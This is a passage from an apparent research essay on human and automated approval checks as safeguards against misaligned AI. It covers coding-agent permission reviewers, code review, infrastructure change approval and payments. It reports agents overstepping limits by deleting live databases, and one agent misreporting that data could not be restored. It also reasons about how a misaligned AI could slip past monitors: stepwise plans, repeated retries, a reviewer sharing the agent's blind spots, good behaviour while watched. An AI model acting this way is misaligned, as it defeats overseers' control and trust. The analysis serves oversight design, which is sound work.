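That is less than two independent checks would achieve. If the testers had been as good on the commands that auto mode allowed as on the rest, they would have caught about 16 of those 116, but they caught only 6. Testers refused about 15 per cent of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5 per cent of those it missed, so they tended to miss the same commands as the software, perhaps because some commands looked less dangerous to both.

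Testers showed clear signs of approval fatigue, refusing about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. Part of the testers' decline may come from differences between them, because someone who clicks yes without reading reaches the fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic does not report whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point in the session.

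Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because even fresh testers caught only about 17 per cent of dangerous commands. Cutting the number of prompts might get a company's reviewers back to that rate, but to improve on it, the company would probably also have to show them what a command will do.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions when auto mode is the default. Anthropic commissioned the study and benefits from the result, because a product that interrupts less is easier to sell.

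The testers were also not working on their own code. A developer who could lose a week's work has more reason to read a prompt, and may recognise the name of a live database that a stranger would not. But people who know that someone is evaluating them should be more careful than usual, and the 97 per cent approval rate in ordinary use does not suggest that real users are much more careful. Developers working on their own projects probably do somewhat better than 13.6 per cent, but they would have to do far better to match auto mode on commands like these.

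Auto mode's 89 per cent is less certain than the number of testers suggests, because Anthropic does not report how many different commands it used. If there were only a few dozen, each shown to many people, auto mode faced only a few dozen distinct problems, even though the study tested people 1,053 times.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each one for how much harm the agent did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained harm that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. The setting was not artificial, but users chose their own modes, and those who followed Anthropic's advice to use Manual mode for sensitive work had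 more to damage. The percentages also depend on what gets flagged. If a blocked attempt is enough to flag an auto mode session, the auto mode group will contain many sessions in which nothing bad happened, which would lower its percentage even if auto mode were no safer.

Two tests by outsiders gave very different results. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer in response, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. The miss rate over all the attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) had earlier tested auto mode on 128 prompts that made the user's aim clear but not the limits of what the agent was allowed to do. Auto mode let through 81 per cent of the actions that went too far. Among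 the actions it examined, the reviewer missed 70.3 per cent of those that went too far and blocked 31.9 per cent of those that didn't.

| Test of auto mode, 2026 | Dangerous actions missed |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data (Anthropic, March) | 5.7% |
| 52 real cases of an agent going too far (Anthropic, March) | 17% |
| Tasks with unclear limits (Ji and colleagues, April) | 81% |
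| Clearly dangerous commands from the tester study (Anthropic, August) | 11% |
| Apollo Research's attacks, after improvements (Anthropic, August) | 7% |

Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their result and Anthropic's 17 per cent to a different kind of workload. Anthropic has also changed the reviewer since April, and people might do badly on the same tasks. Still, it makes sense that auto mode does well when the danger is visible in the command itself and badly when the danger depends on what the user meant to allow.

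This matters for AI takeover because a misaligned AI that plans ahead would prefer a series of steps that each look like ordinary work. The tester study included no such series, so it shows only that an automated reviewer is better than a bored person at noticing one blatant command, not which would do better against a plan spread over many steps. A reviewer that receives every command in a session has an advantage over a developer who has forgotten the earlier ones, but nobody has measured how much that helps.

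Auto mode hands control back to the developer only after three blocks in a row, so an agent can try repeatedly to get a command through. Even with blatant commands, which are caught 89 per cent of the time, an agent that made three independent attempts would get at least one through about 30 per cent of the time. The attempts would not be independent, though, since a reviewer that blocks a command once will probably block a similar one. A developer who reads the first notification could also stop the agent sooner.

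### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI released a similar system, Auto-review, in April 2026. Because Codex works in a sandbox, it already asked for permission less often than Claude Code did in Manual mode. Auto-review sends the remaining requests to a second model. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have interrupted a person. Auto-review approved 713 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

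In a sample from March, Auto-review approved 99.1 per cent of the requests it received, a higher rate than Claude Code's users. But it also refused 90.3 per cent of artificial cases in which an agent went too far, and 99.3 per cent of cases covering three kinds of prompt injection. A reviewer can evidently approve nearly everything and still catch most of what is dangerous, so the 97 per cent figure alone proves little about human users. The evidence against human users is the 13.6 per cent figure. Trębacz and colleagues report no human catch rate to compare with Auto-review's.

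The two companies give their reviewers different information. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that its reviewer also receives the agent's messages to the user and the results of relevant commands, and can look up missing facts. This should help the reviewer judge what a command will affect, but it also exposes it to the persuasion and planted instructions that Anthropic tries to keep out. Codex stops work after three refusals in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. A user can approve one retry of a refused action, but the reviewer may refuse it again if company policy doesn't let users override that kind of block.

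Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare its auto mode with OpenAI's Auto-review. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 per cent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of that gap came from the underlying models. With approval checks switched off, 0.09 per cent of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models and 19.03 per cent against OpenAI's. Auto-review prevented about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, while auto mode had almost none to prevent. By the time Anthropic published the results, OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic's result but wanted more independent confirmation (Willison 2026).

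Trębacz and colleagues state that Auto-review "should not be understood as a mechanism for protecting against model scheming", in which a model strategically hides its aims. Such a model could make requests that look harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where nothing triggers a review. They also recommend other kinds of monitoring, such as reading the model's written reasoning. Anthropic is slightly more hopeful, noting that a model that hides its intentions can still break a rule and get caught. The two positions are compatible because a scheming model may or may not need to break a rule.

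Each reviewer also comes from the same company as the agent it checks. Auto mode's reviewer runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default. If a programmer also uses Sonnet 5 as the agent, the same model does the work and reviews it, so a misaligned agent would share the reviewer's blind spots. The six extra commands that testers caught don't show how much a person would add in that case, because the study's dangerous commands did not come from an opponent trying to exploit the reviewer.

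### Where people still approve

Some developers keep human approval where a mistake would do the most harm. Vorwerck's examples are customers Anthropic chose to feature, so they probably aren't typical, but even these enthusiasts limit their use of auto mode. A cloud engineer at the software company Gusto turns it off when working on live infrastructure and checks each step by hand. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, an engineer who uses auto mode for all his coding switches it off when Claude reviews a colleague's work, and reads each review before it goes out. A manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

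For most other work, the human check moves to the end of the job. The Nuro engineer started an agent at 10 p.m., let it run until 5 a.m. and found three finished pull requests in the morning. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which another developer can review before it takes effect. Auto mode's default rules forbid the agent to merge a pull request that no human has approved. This makes the later review more important. Auto mode users on the Team and Enterprise plans also produce about 25 per cent more pull requests, so there is more to review.

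## Code review before release

After a coding agent fixes a billing error in a web shop, it opens a pull request that shows the old and new lines side by side. Automated tests run, and a developer reads the change and either asks for corrections or approves it. Someone then merges the approved change into the main copy of the code, from which the company builds its next release. A release of a library that other programs use may reach millions of machines. A misaligned AI that got a harmful change merged into such a library could reach all of them at once, perhaps including machines that run or monitor AI systems.

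Many projects rely on custom alone to have a second developer review each change. A project can enforce this review by protecting its main branch (the copy that releases come from) on a hosting service such as GitHub, which then rejects any change without the required approvals.

### The two-person rule

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a voluntary standard for protecting software against tampering. Both SLSA's *Requirements*, an early draft, and its newer source-code rules require two-person review only at the highest level. Level 4 of SLSA's *Source* requires two trusted persons, who must be human, to agree to every change to a protected branch. The author can be one of the two. If the author edits the change during review, someone must review the edits too, so nobody can get approval for a harmless version and then merge a different one. SLSA lists resistance to insider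 threats among the benefits of Level 4, and a misaligned coding agent would be such a threat.

The wording still allows AI-written changes to avoid a second reader. An organisation may give a "trusted robot" a permanent exception, which lets it merge changes that two people have not reviewed. SLSA's examples are narrow, such as Dependabot, which updates the outside code a project relies on. The rule requires that no one person can alter the robot's code or identity, but it doesn't limit the exception to simple bots. A developer can also submit an agent's work under her own name without reading it. She then counts as one of the two people, so the change satisfies the rule after only one person has read it. If the agent submits the same work from its own account, two people have to agree to it.

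### How much of the code people read

Reviewers have far more to read than they did two years ago. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company's code output per engineer tripled in a year. The Decoder reports that by the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Houck's *What are code reviews even for?* (2026) reports that over a year at Meta, changes per developer rose by 51 per cent and lines per change by 106 per cent, which together would mean about three times as much code per developer. Lines of code are a fair measure of how much reviewers have to read, though a poor one of useful work. The share of changes that Meta's reviewers got to within 24 hours was falling.

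The best public evidence on who reviews code comes from GitHub. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) traced pull requests in 2,860 public repositories that had received them from both people and AI agents. They identified agents by account names, branch names and similar marks, so code that a developer pasted in from a chatbot could count as human. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had no human review. By February 2026 the share was about 12 per cent, slightly below the share for human pull requests, which held steady at 14 per cent. The median agent pull request took about 20 minutes to merge in May 2025 and two to three hours by early 2026, when the median human one took about eight hours.

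Developers seem to have tried merging agents' work unread and then changed their minds. But these figures count a pull request as reviewed even if only its author took part, and for an agent's work that usually means the developer who set the agent its task. Agarwal and colleagues also worked out who took part, averaging over projects and the whole period.

| People who took part in the review | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
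| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Someone other than the author took part in about 25 per cent of agents' pull requests and 48 per cent of people's, counting the developer who launched the agent as the author. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the comparison reverses if the agent counts as the author, because the developer is then a second person involved. The right count depends on the threat. A dishonest employee who uses an agent as a tool can approve his own pull request unchecked, but a misaligned agent does face a check if the developer reads the change. However, the developer wants the job finished and may have ten more waiting.

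More pull requests may be getting a reviewer while each reviewer reads less. Half of the agents' pull requests drew no review comments, compared with 38 per cent of people's. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time.

Other samples show less human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) covers 33,596 agent pull requests, merged or not, in repositories with at least 100 stars. About 61 per cent had no review, and AI alone reviewed most of the rest, so a person took part in reviewing only 16 per cent. But in repositories where agents' and people's pull requests could be compared, people took part in reviewing 30 per cent of the agents' and 31 per cent of the people's. The low total therefore seems to result more from which projects use agents heavily than from reviewers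 neglecting agents' code. In those same repositories, however, about a quarter of the human comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, compared with under 2 per cent on people's work.

Amplifying's *Coding Agents* covers a much smaller sample of 230 agent pull requests merged in May and June 2026, of which 44 per cent had no human reviewer. This is a reason to be cautious about the 12 per cent figure, but the two samples differ too much to show that review declined after February.

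The evidence is weaker for commercial software, most of which is not in public repositories. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, in which 47 per cent of respondents said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code that those agents had written. Only 26 per cent were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

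*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) reports that, in a sample of 3,109 pull requests, 45 per cent of those reviewed only by AI were merged, compared with 68 per cent of those reviewed only by humans. This is probably because maintainers choose to spend their time reviewing changes that look worth having.

### How AI companies review their own code

OpenAI has tried working with almost no required human review. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team that spent five months building an internal product in which Codex wrote every line, including the tests. Three engineers, later seven, got through about 1,500 pull requests. The engineers could review the code but didn't have to, and Codex often merged its own work. The product came to roughly a million lines, or more than 600 per pull request. At 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, each engineer would have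 had to read over 2,000 lines a day to review everything.

Lopopolo argues that when agents work this fast, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive", and adds that the same policy would be irresponsible for a slower team. This is probably right for bugs in a product with a few hundred internal users, but a team can easily correct a mistake only if someone knows about it.

The change at Anthropic came in steps. Fortune (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic as saying he shipped 22 pull requests one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude. Reading each of the 27 for fifteen minutes would take almost seven hours. In March, Anthropic released Code Review, a tool in which several AI agents search a pull request for bugs, discard false alarms and rank the rest. On Anthropic's own code, it raised the share of pull requests with substantive comments from 16 to 54 per cent. Humans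 still decided whether to approve pull requests.

By October, the team that makes Claude Code was trying to minimise human review time without increasing incidents or reverts, which are changes the team has to undo (Wang, 2026, *How the Claude Code team does code review*). InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026) describes layers of automated checks and AI review, and whether a human must also approve a change depends on risk. Claude writes about 90 per cent of the team's code, and according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), nobody keeps a complete picture of it in their head. One pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight.

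Tracking reverts and incidents is a sensible way to monitor for ordinary bugs, which sooner or later break something, but it is nearly useless against deliberate sabotage. A hidden backdoor causes no incident until somebody uses or finds it, so a team could eliminate human review, see both numbers stay flat, and conclude that removing review had done no harm.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

In 2024 a backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux, came close to reaching a large share of the world's servers. Lasse Collin had maintained the tools for years as an unpaid hobby. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), someone using the name Jia Tan began sending in small, harmless improvements in October 2021. The following spring, other accounts, probably fakes, complained about the slow pace and pressed Collin to hand over some control, even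 after Collin mentioned long-term mental health problems. By the end of 2022 Tan could merge changes directly and, The Intercept (2024) reports, add code without anyone's approval. Tan did ordinary maintenance work for another year, then in February 2024 merged and released the backdoor, which would have let its owner run commands on affected machines without logging in.

By then there was no approval step for Tan's changes, because Collin's earlier approval of Tan as a person worked as a standing authorisation for everything Tan did afterwards. A two-person rule would have required Collin or a third maintainer to approve each change. That might not have been enough, since Collin trusted Tan and had little time. The project's records list Collin as having merged another of Tan's harmful changes five days after the backdoor went in, and according to the timeline, Collin probably just missed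 the problem. But the rule would at least have given Collin a chance to refuse the backdoor.

Tan got the power to merge code fourteen months after first contributing to XZ. A company can give an AI agent the same power in an afternoon by changing a setting. OpenAI's team let Codex merge its own work within months, although on a product with far fewer users than XZ.

Andres Freund, an engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, made the backdoor public on 29 March, about five weeks after its release, in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024). In a comment the same day, he wrote that finding it had "required a lot of coincidences" (andresfreund, 2024, *A backdoor in xz*). He was measuring small differences in speed and wanted the machine quiet. Failed login attempts were using a surprising amount of processor time, even though they should have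 ended at once. He said he hadn't noticed this while logging in, although the popular story is that he noticed a slow login. He traced the time to XZ's code, became suspicious, and then remembered an odd warning from an automated test of PostgreSQL a few weeks earlier.

Nobody had asked Freund to check XZ, and he started from the finished program's behavior rather than a proposed change. He knew roughly how much work a failed login should take, and his measurements showed it was taking slightly more. He was also free to spend time on something unrelated to his task. Automation helped, since the earlier warning came from a test, but someone had to be curious enough to look into it. Users of Red Hat's versions of Linux had run into similar errors in early March, and Tan had answered them with a false fix.

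Slow adoption also helped, because most Linux distributions that had taken the new versions had put them only in pre-release editions. That is why Tan and at least one helper account were pressing for faster updates. Freund would have found the backdoor too late if every server had updated on the first day. Nobody can say how often this kind of luck works, because undiscovered backdoors can't be counted.

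AI could supply some of this attention. When Anthropic's Code Review checked a change to TrueNAS, an open-source storage system, it found an old bug in adjacent code that a person reading only the change would probably not have looked for. An agent running benchmarks could investigate every odd result without getting bored, if its operator paid for the time. But it might not report a result that served its own aims.

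### What a human reviewer adds

When AI writes the code, the tests and the first review, passing tests and a clean review are weaker evidence of correct code than they seem. An agent that has misunderstood a billing rule will probably write a test that contains the same mistake. People also often leave the tests unreviewed. Among the projects in Agarwal and colleagues' sample that merged work without review, 69 per cent of agents' pull requests for tests got no human review, compared with 25 per cent of their bug fixes.

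As in auto mode, the AI reviewer may share the agent's blind spots. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe an AI reviewer that checks every pull request at OpenAI and runs on the same underlying model as Codex, the coding agent. When they tested it on bugs that people had already confirmed, it consistently found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than in Codex's code. On real pull requests, authors changed the code after 46 per cent of its comments on Codex's work and 53 per cent of its comments on people's. The researchers consider these rates similar enough to suggest that oversight is not weakening much, but say they have no clean way to measure whether a model learns to get around its own checks.

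OpenAI's reviewer also keeps quiet on purpose, because developers ignore a tool that raises too many false alarms. It should make a comment only if this sum is positive:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose checking a comment takes an hour, and a false alarm also damages developers' trust by the equivalent of another hour. If missing a bug would do harm equal to ten hours of work, the comment is worth making once the estimated chance of a bug reaches about 18 per cent. For a possible backdoor that would do harm equal to 10,000 hours, a 0.02 per cent chance is enough. A reviewer tuned for ordinary bugs, like a busy person, will probably not report suspicions that faint. A company could run a second reviewer with a lower threshold on the small part of its code that controls permissions and monitoring, and accept the false alarms there.

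The case for AI review is still strong. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic's AI reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents. Those bugs had all passed the checks in use at the time. Human reviewers also catch problems. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Hassan, 2025) examined 567 Claude Code pull requests in 157 open-source projects. Maintainers accepted 84 per cent, but 45 per cent of the accepted ones needed further changes, especially to fix bugs, improve documentation and meet project standards. Newer agents presumably need less correction.

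None of these studies gave people and AI the same pull requests with planted security flaws, as Anthropic's tester study did with single commands. Anthropic's retrospective study of incidents can't fill this gap because it covers only bugs that had already got past review, which leaves out any that people catch and AI misses. It would be surprising if a hurried developer were still better than the best models at finding subtle flaws.

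The better reason to have a person review a change is that they know what it was for. A developer reviewing a billing fix may miss a subtle arithmetic error, but can ask why the fix alters the code that decides who may log in. Asking that takes little expertise, but the change must be small enough to read. A company short of reviewers could require a person's approval for any change to logins, permissions, logging or the release process, and let AI approve the rest. People would have to set that list in advance and approve any changes to it, because an agent that rated the risk of its own work could decide whether a person reviewed it.

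## Changes to live infrastructure

Approved code does nothing until someone puts it on the machines that customers use. Engineers can also change live infrastructure without new code, for example by adding servers, opening a network connection, deleting a database or giving an account more permissions. A misaligned AI that could make such changes freely might acquire computing capacity for itself or switch off the logs that record its activity.

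### How organisations approve a change

Traditionally, a team that wants to change a live system fills in a change ticket. According to sysdesign-wiki's *CAB approval gate (anti-pattern)*, which argues against this procedure, the ticket usually describes the change, how risky it is, how to undo it and when it should happen. A change advisory board, a committee with members from departments such as operations, security and compliance, then approves or rejects the ticket. If the board approves it, the team makes the change in a maintenance window, perhaps at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, when few customers will notice a failure.

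O'Reilly's *Optimizing change management (phase 3)* notes that a large organisation may make dozens or hundreds of changes a day, far too many for a board to review at a weekly meeting. At 100 changes per working day, a two-hour weekly meeting would leave about 14 seconds for each. Many organisations therefore give standing authorisation to routine types of change.

A board also has to trust a ticket written by the person or agent who wants the change. Cloud software can offer a more direct check by computing what a change would do and showing a reviewer before it takes effect. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, describes one version at Railway, a company that hosts other firms' software. Customers collect their changes in a batch, see how the new setup would differ from the current one, and can discard any item before they deploy. An agent could write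 a misleading ticket, but it has less influence over a list of differences that the software computes from the change itself. The reviewer still has to understand the list, and a single altered network rule can expose a database to the internet.

### Whether outside approval prevents failures

The best-known research on change boards comes from DORA, a software delivery research programme that Google acquired. It finds that approval by people outside the team slows delivery without making systems more reliable. *Accelerate*, a 2018 book by DORA's founders (quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*), reports that teams needing such approval took longer to deliver changes, delivered them less often and took longer to restore service after a failure. Outside approval was not correlated with the change fail rate, the share of changes that cause a service failure.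 DORA's 2019 survey also found no evidence that formal outside review lowered this rate.

DORA's explanation is that teams facing a slow board save up their changes and release them together. If twenty changes go live at once and the site fails, any of them could be the cause. DORA recommends that a colleague review each change during development, with automated tests and monitoring to catch what the colleague misses. The board would instead coordinate teams and advise on large business decisions. This keeps separation of duties, since someone other than the author still has to approve the change, but the approver is a person who understands the work.

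The surveys ask volunteers to describe their own teams' practices and results, and DORA then looks for correlations in the answers. Someone who resents a slow board may give its results a low rating. Companies with fragile systems also have more reason to set up a board. If boards prevent some failures but exist mostly where failures are common, the two effects could cancel out and leave no correlation. The claim that boards cause delay is therefore more secure than the claim that they prevent no failures.

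Separate research by the consultancy Forrester is broadly consistent with DORA's. *The New Change Management* reports that sending every change to a board had no correlation with availability or the failure rate, but that effective change management in general had some of the study's strongest correlations with availability. Boards may therefore do badly partly because they spend so much of their time on low-risk changes.

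Britain's Financial Conduct Authority examined about a million changes at financial firms. According to the findings quoted in sysdesign-wiki, boards approved over 90 per cent of the major changes they reviewed, and some boards rejected none in 2019. Those boards therefore approved any harmful change that reached them that year. sysdesign-wiki concludes that a board that approves everything cannot be filtering out risk. Such a board may still do some good, because a team that must submit a plan for undoing its change has to write one, and a team may drop a change it can't defend.

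None of this research measures deliberate sabotage, which a change fail rate misses for the same reason a count of reverts does. A colleague who knows the system is probably more likely to spot sabotage than a distant committee is. But the committee is more independent, which matters most if everyone on the team uses the same AI agent to write and check changes.

### Three accidents with agents

Agents have already damaged live systems by mistake. As far as anyone knows, none of the agents in the following cases was seeking power, but the systems let each one act without human approval.

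In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying out Replit's coding agent. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes and told the agent not to proceed without human approval. According to SFist (2025), he had also told it to show him every proposed change first. The agent could still act without waiting for his answer, so these instructions were not an approval step. It then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he later recovered it himself.

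Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate customers' test databases from their live ones, improve its recovery tools and build a planning-only mode for the agent. Separating the databases protects better than a clearer instruction, because it works even if the agent ignores the user.

The second accident happened at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, in December 2025. The Standard, citing the Financial Times, reports that engineers let AWS's coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers used. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon denies that AI was the cause and blames user error. It says that the cause was a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), which could have led to the same result with any other tool or with an engineer working by hand. It also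 says that the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one of 39 regions.

An AWS spokesperson, quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*, said that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, asks for authorisation by default before it acts. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* relays a report that Kiro normally needs sign-off from two people to push changes, but that in this case it had its operator's permissions. Amazon told the Financial Times, as quoted in The Decoder, that those permissions were "broader" than expected. Together these reports suggest that AWS had a sign-off step and that a mistake in the permissions let the agent act without it. Amazon is probably right that a careless engineer could have done the same damage, but a misaligned AI could also use such a mistake to bypass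 the sign-off.

In April 2026 a coding agent in the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* gives the account of PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, who reported a 30-hour outage. Abdelwahab explains that the agent was trying to fix something unrelated and used an access token, a digital key, that covered everything in PocketOS's account with Railway, which hosted the database. Whoever created the token had in effect approved in advance anything done with it. Railway's interface for other programs carried out the deletion at once, whereas a person deleting the same data through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to change their mind.

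Railway recovered the data and announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) that deletions by programs could now also be undone for 48 hours. That is long enough for a company to notice a missing database, but perhaps not an extra permission on an account. Railway also now requires a human, rather than an AI agent, to run one command that deletes files from a customer's storage. In this case, the use of agents led Railway to add an approval step where there was none, though the rule depends on the software recognising that an agent is running the command.

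### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site had four severe incidents in a week, including one that kept customers from checking out for six hours, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* then relayed a Financial Times report that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. That would mean a large company is restoring human approval because of AI.

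Amazon says that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools are false. It told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior sign-off. It also says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that AI-written code caused none of them. However, according to Roytburg, the Financial Times saw two versions of a document for the meeting about the outages, and the earlier one listed AI-assisted changes as a factor. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, also wrote to staff that Amazon would introduce "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site.

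The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports that these measures covered about 335 systems that handle functions such as orders and payments. Treadwell described the measures as temporary in a document that NDTV quotes from Business Insider. Amazon therefore probably did tighten its checks for a time, but whether it ever required senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes remains in dispute. AWS's response to the Kiro disruption is a better example of a restored sign-off, because Amazon itself announced that it had made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

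DORA warns companies against adding approvals after a run of failures, because slower approval leads to larger batches of changes, which lead to more failures. It also advises them to give risky changes more scrutiny than routine ones. A temporary measure for 335 critical systems fits that advice better than a rule for every AI-assisted change would have.

Human approval might not have prevented the one incident that Amazon links to an AI tool, because a person was already deciding what to do. An engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A second engineer could have caught the mistake by knowing the system well or checking another source, but not by asking the same tool.

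### What cloud agents may do alone

AWS and Microsoft both sell agents that investigate and repair failures in customers' systems. The AWS agent could originally only investigate and advise. In June 2026, AWS stated that the agent's tools could not change a customer's resources, apart from opening tickets and support cases, so that instructions planted in a log file could not make it do damage. According to AWS's *What's new*, from 25 August the agent could also create and modify resources if the customer switched this on. The agent, now called AWS Ops Agent, proposes an exact operation, its target and the steps to reverse it, and AWS promises that "nothing runs until you approve".

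In *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, Takayama (2026) tested the new ability on two deliberately broken networks. In one, the agent asked to add a missing network route, waited for someone to click Approve, and then restored the service. In the other, it could not make the repair because the necessary operation was not on AWS's list of actions the agent may take. Each approval gives the agent temporary permissions for that operation alone, and AWS logs who approved it.

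The agent refuses some operations even when a human approves them. It will not delete resources, alter the boundaries on its permissions, or pass a role to another service, because that could indirectly extend its own reach. These refusals may be a better obstacle to a misaligned AI than the Approve button, since a tired operator cannot override them with a click. They cover only the AWS operations the agent performs, and AWS warns that tools a customer connects to the agent may lack the same controls.

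A single approval can also cover both a code change and its release to a live system. In a design that AWS published for its customers, an agent writes the repair as a pull request, a developer approves it, and software then deploys it automatically. The code review is the only human approval in this process, so if the developer approves the request after only skimming it, no one has carefully checked the change before it goes live.

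Microsoft allows its agent more freedom. In July 2025 Microsoft told users that its Azure SRE Agent needed their approval for any action it took on their behalf. Microsoft's *Run Modes* now describes a choice between Review mode, in which a person approves or denies each proposal, and Autonomous mode, in which the agent acts immediately and reports afterwards. Microsoft recommends Review mode for production systems and critical infrastructure, much as Anthropic recommends human review of high-stakes production changes. Microsoft says the agent can carry out any action available through Azure's command-line tool, but the agent also needs permission to reach the resource.

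Microsoft calls this "graduated trust" and advises customers to start in Review mode and move to Autonomous once they are confident in how the agent handles a type of problem. This is reasonable for ordinary faults, but it takes many approvals to justify much confidence. An agent that made a serious mistake in one of every fifty repairs on average would have a 36 per cent chance of completing fifty without one. A good record is even weaker evidence that an AI is aligned, because a misaligned AI would have a reason to behave well while someone was checking.

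### Power grids and phone networks

For decades, power companies have let machines act without human approval of each action. When a tree touches a power line, a relay disconnects the line in a fraction of a second, too quickly for anyone to approve it, so engineers approve the rule in advance. In North America, some schemes automatically disconnect generators or customers to protect the rest of the grid. Under a standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), PRC-012-2, a regional coordinator must review such a scheme before it enters service, and planners must re-evaluate it at least every five years. These standing approvals each cover one defined response to one defined condition, which is far narrower than permission to run any command that might fix a problem.

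Before a crew does planned work on an electricity transmission line, a control-room operator still authorises the switching that disconnects it. NERC's communication standard, COM-002-4, requires whoever receives a spoken instruction to repeat it, and the operator to confirm that the repetition is correct. The rule is meant to prevent misunderstandings, but it also means that a second person hears each instruction and can question it. Another NERC standard lets recipients decline an instruction that would break safety rules or the law.

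An operator can judge only what the control room's instruments show. Before the blackout of August 2003, which cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, the alarm software at an Ohio utility failed. Its operators did not realise this and did not respond as lines went out of service. Operators who relied on an AI system's summary of the grid would be in a similar position if the summary were wrong.

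Telephone companies also let software adjust their networks, for example by changing antenna settings as traffic shifts. TM Forum, an industry association, grades this autonomy from level 0, where people do everything, to level 5, where the network runs itself. Larger changes, such as replacing core equipment or altering how traffic reaches it, usually still go through a change procedure, but software may set how strict that procedure is.

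In July 2022, an outage cut off more than 12 million customers of the Canadian company Rogers during the sixth stage of a seven-stage network upgrade. A review by the consultancy Xona Partners for Canada's telecoms regulator found that Rogers had initially rated the project as high risk, but that its risk-assessment algorithm lowered the rating to low as the earlier stages succeeded. In the sixth stage, staff removed a filter that limited the routing information reaching the core of the network, and the excess overwhelmed the core equipment. Industry norms call for close scrutiny and laboratory testing of such a change. The five successful stages were poor evidence about the sixth because it involved a different change. A company that lets an agent work autonomously after a series of successful repairs could make the same mistake, unless it limits that autonomy to the kinds of repair that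 people have watched the agent make.

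## Payments

Almost anything a misaligned AI wanted from the outside world would cost money, whether rented servers or a contractor's time, so many otherwise different plans would include a payment. A person usually has to confirm the payment. At an online checkout, the payer sees the total and presses a button, often after giving a fingerprint or a code from the bank.

Banks and companies split payment duties under a rule called maker-checker. One person (the maker) enters a payment, and a second (the checker) compares it with the invoice or instruction behind it and releases the money. The software prevents one login from doing both, and large payments may need a third person. A company's purchasing department decides separately whether to make the purchase at all.

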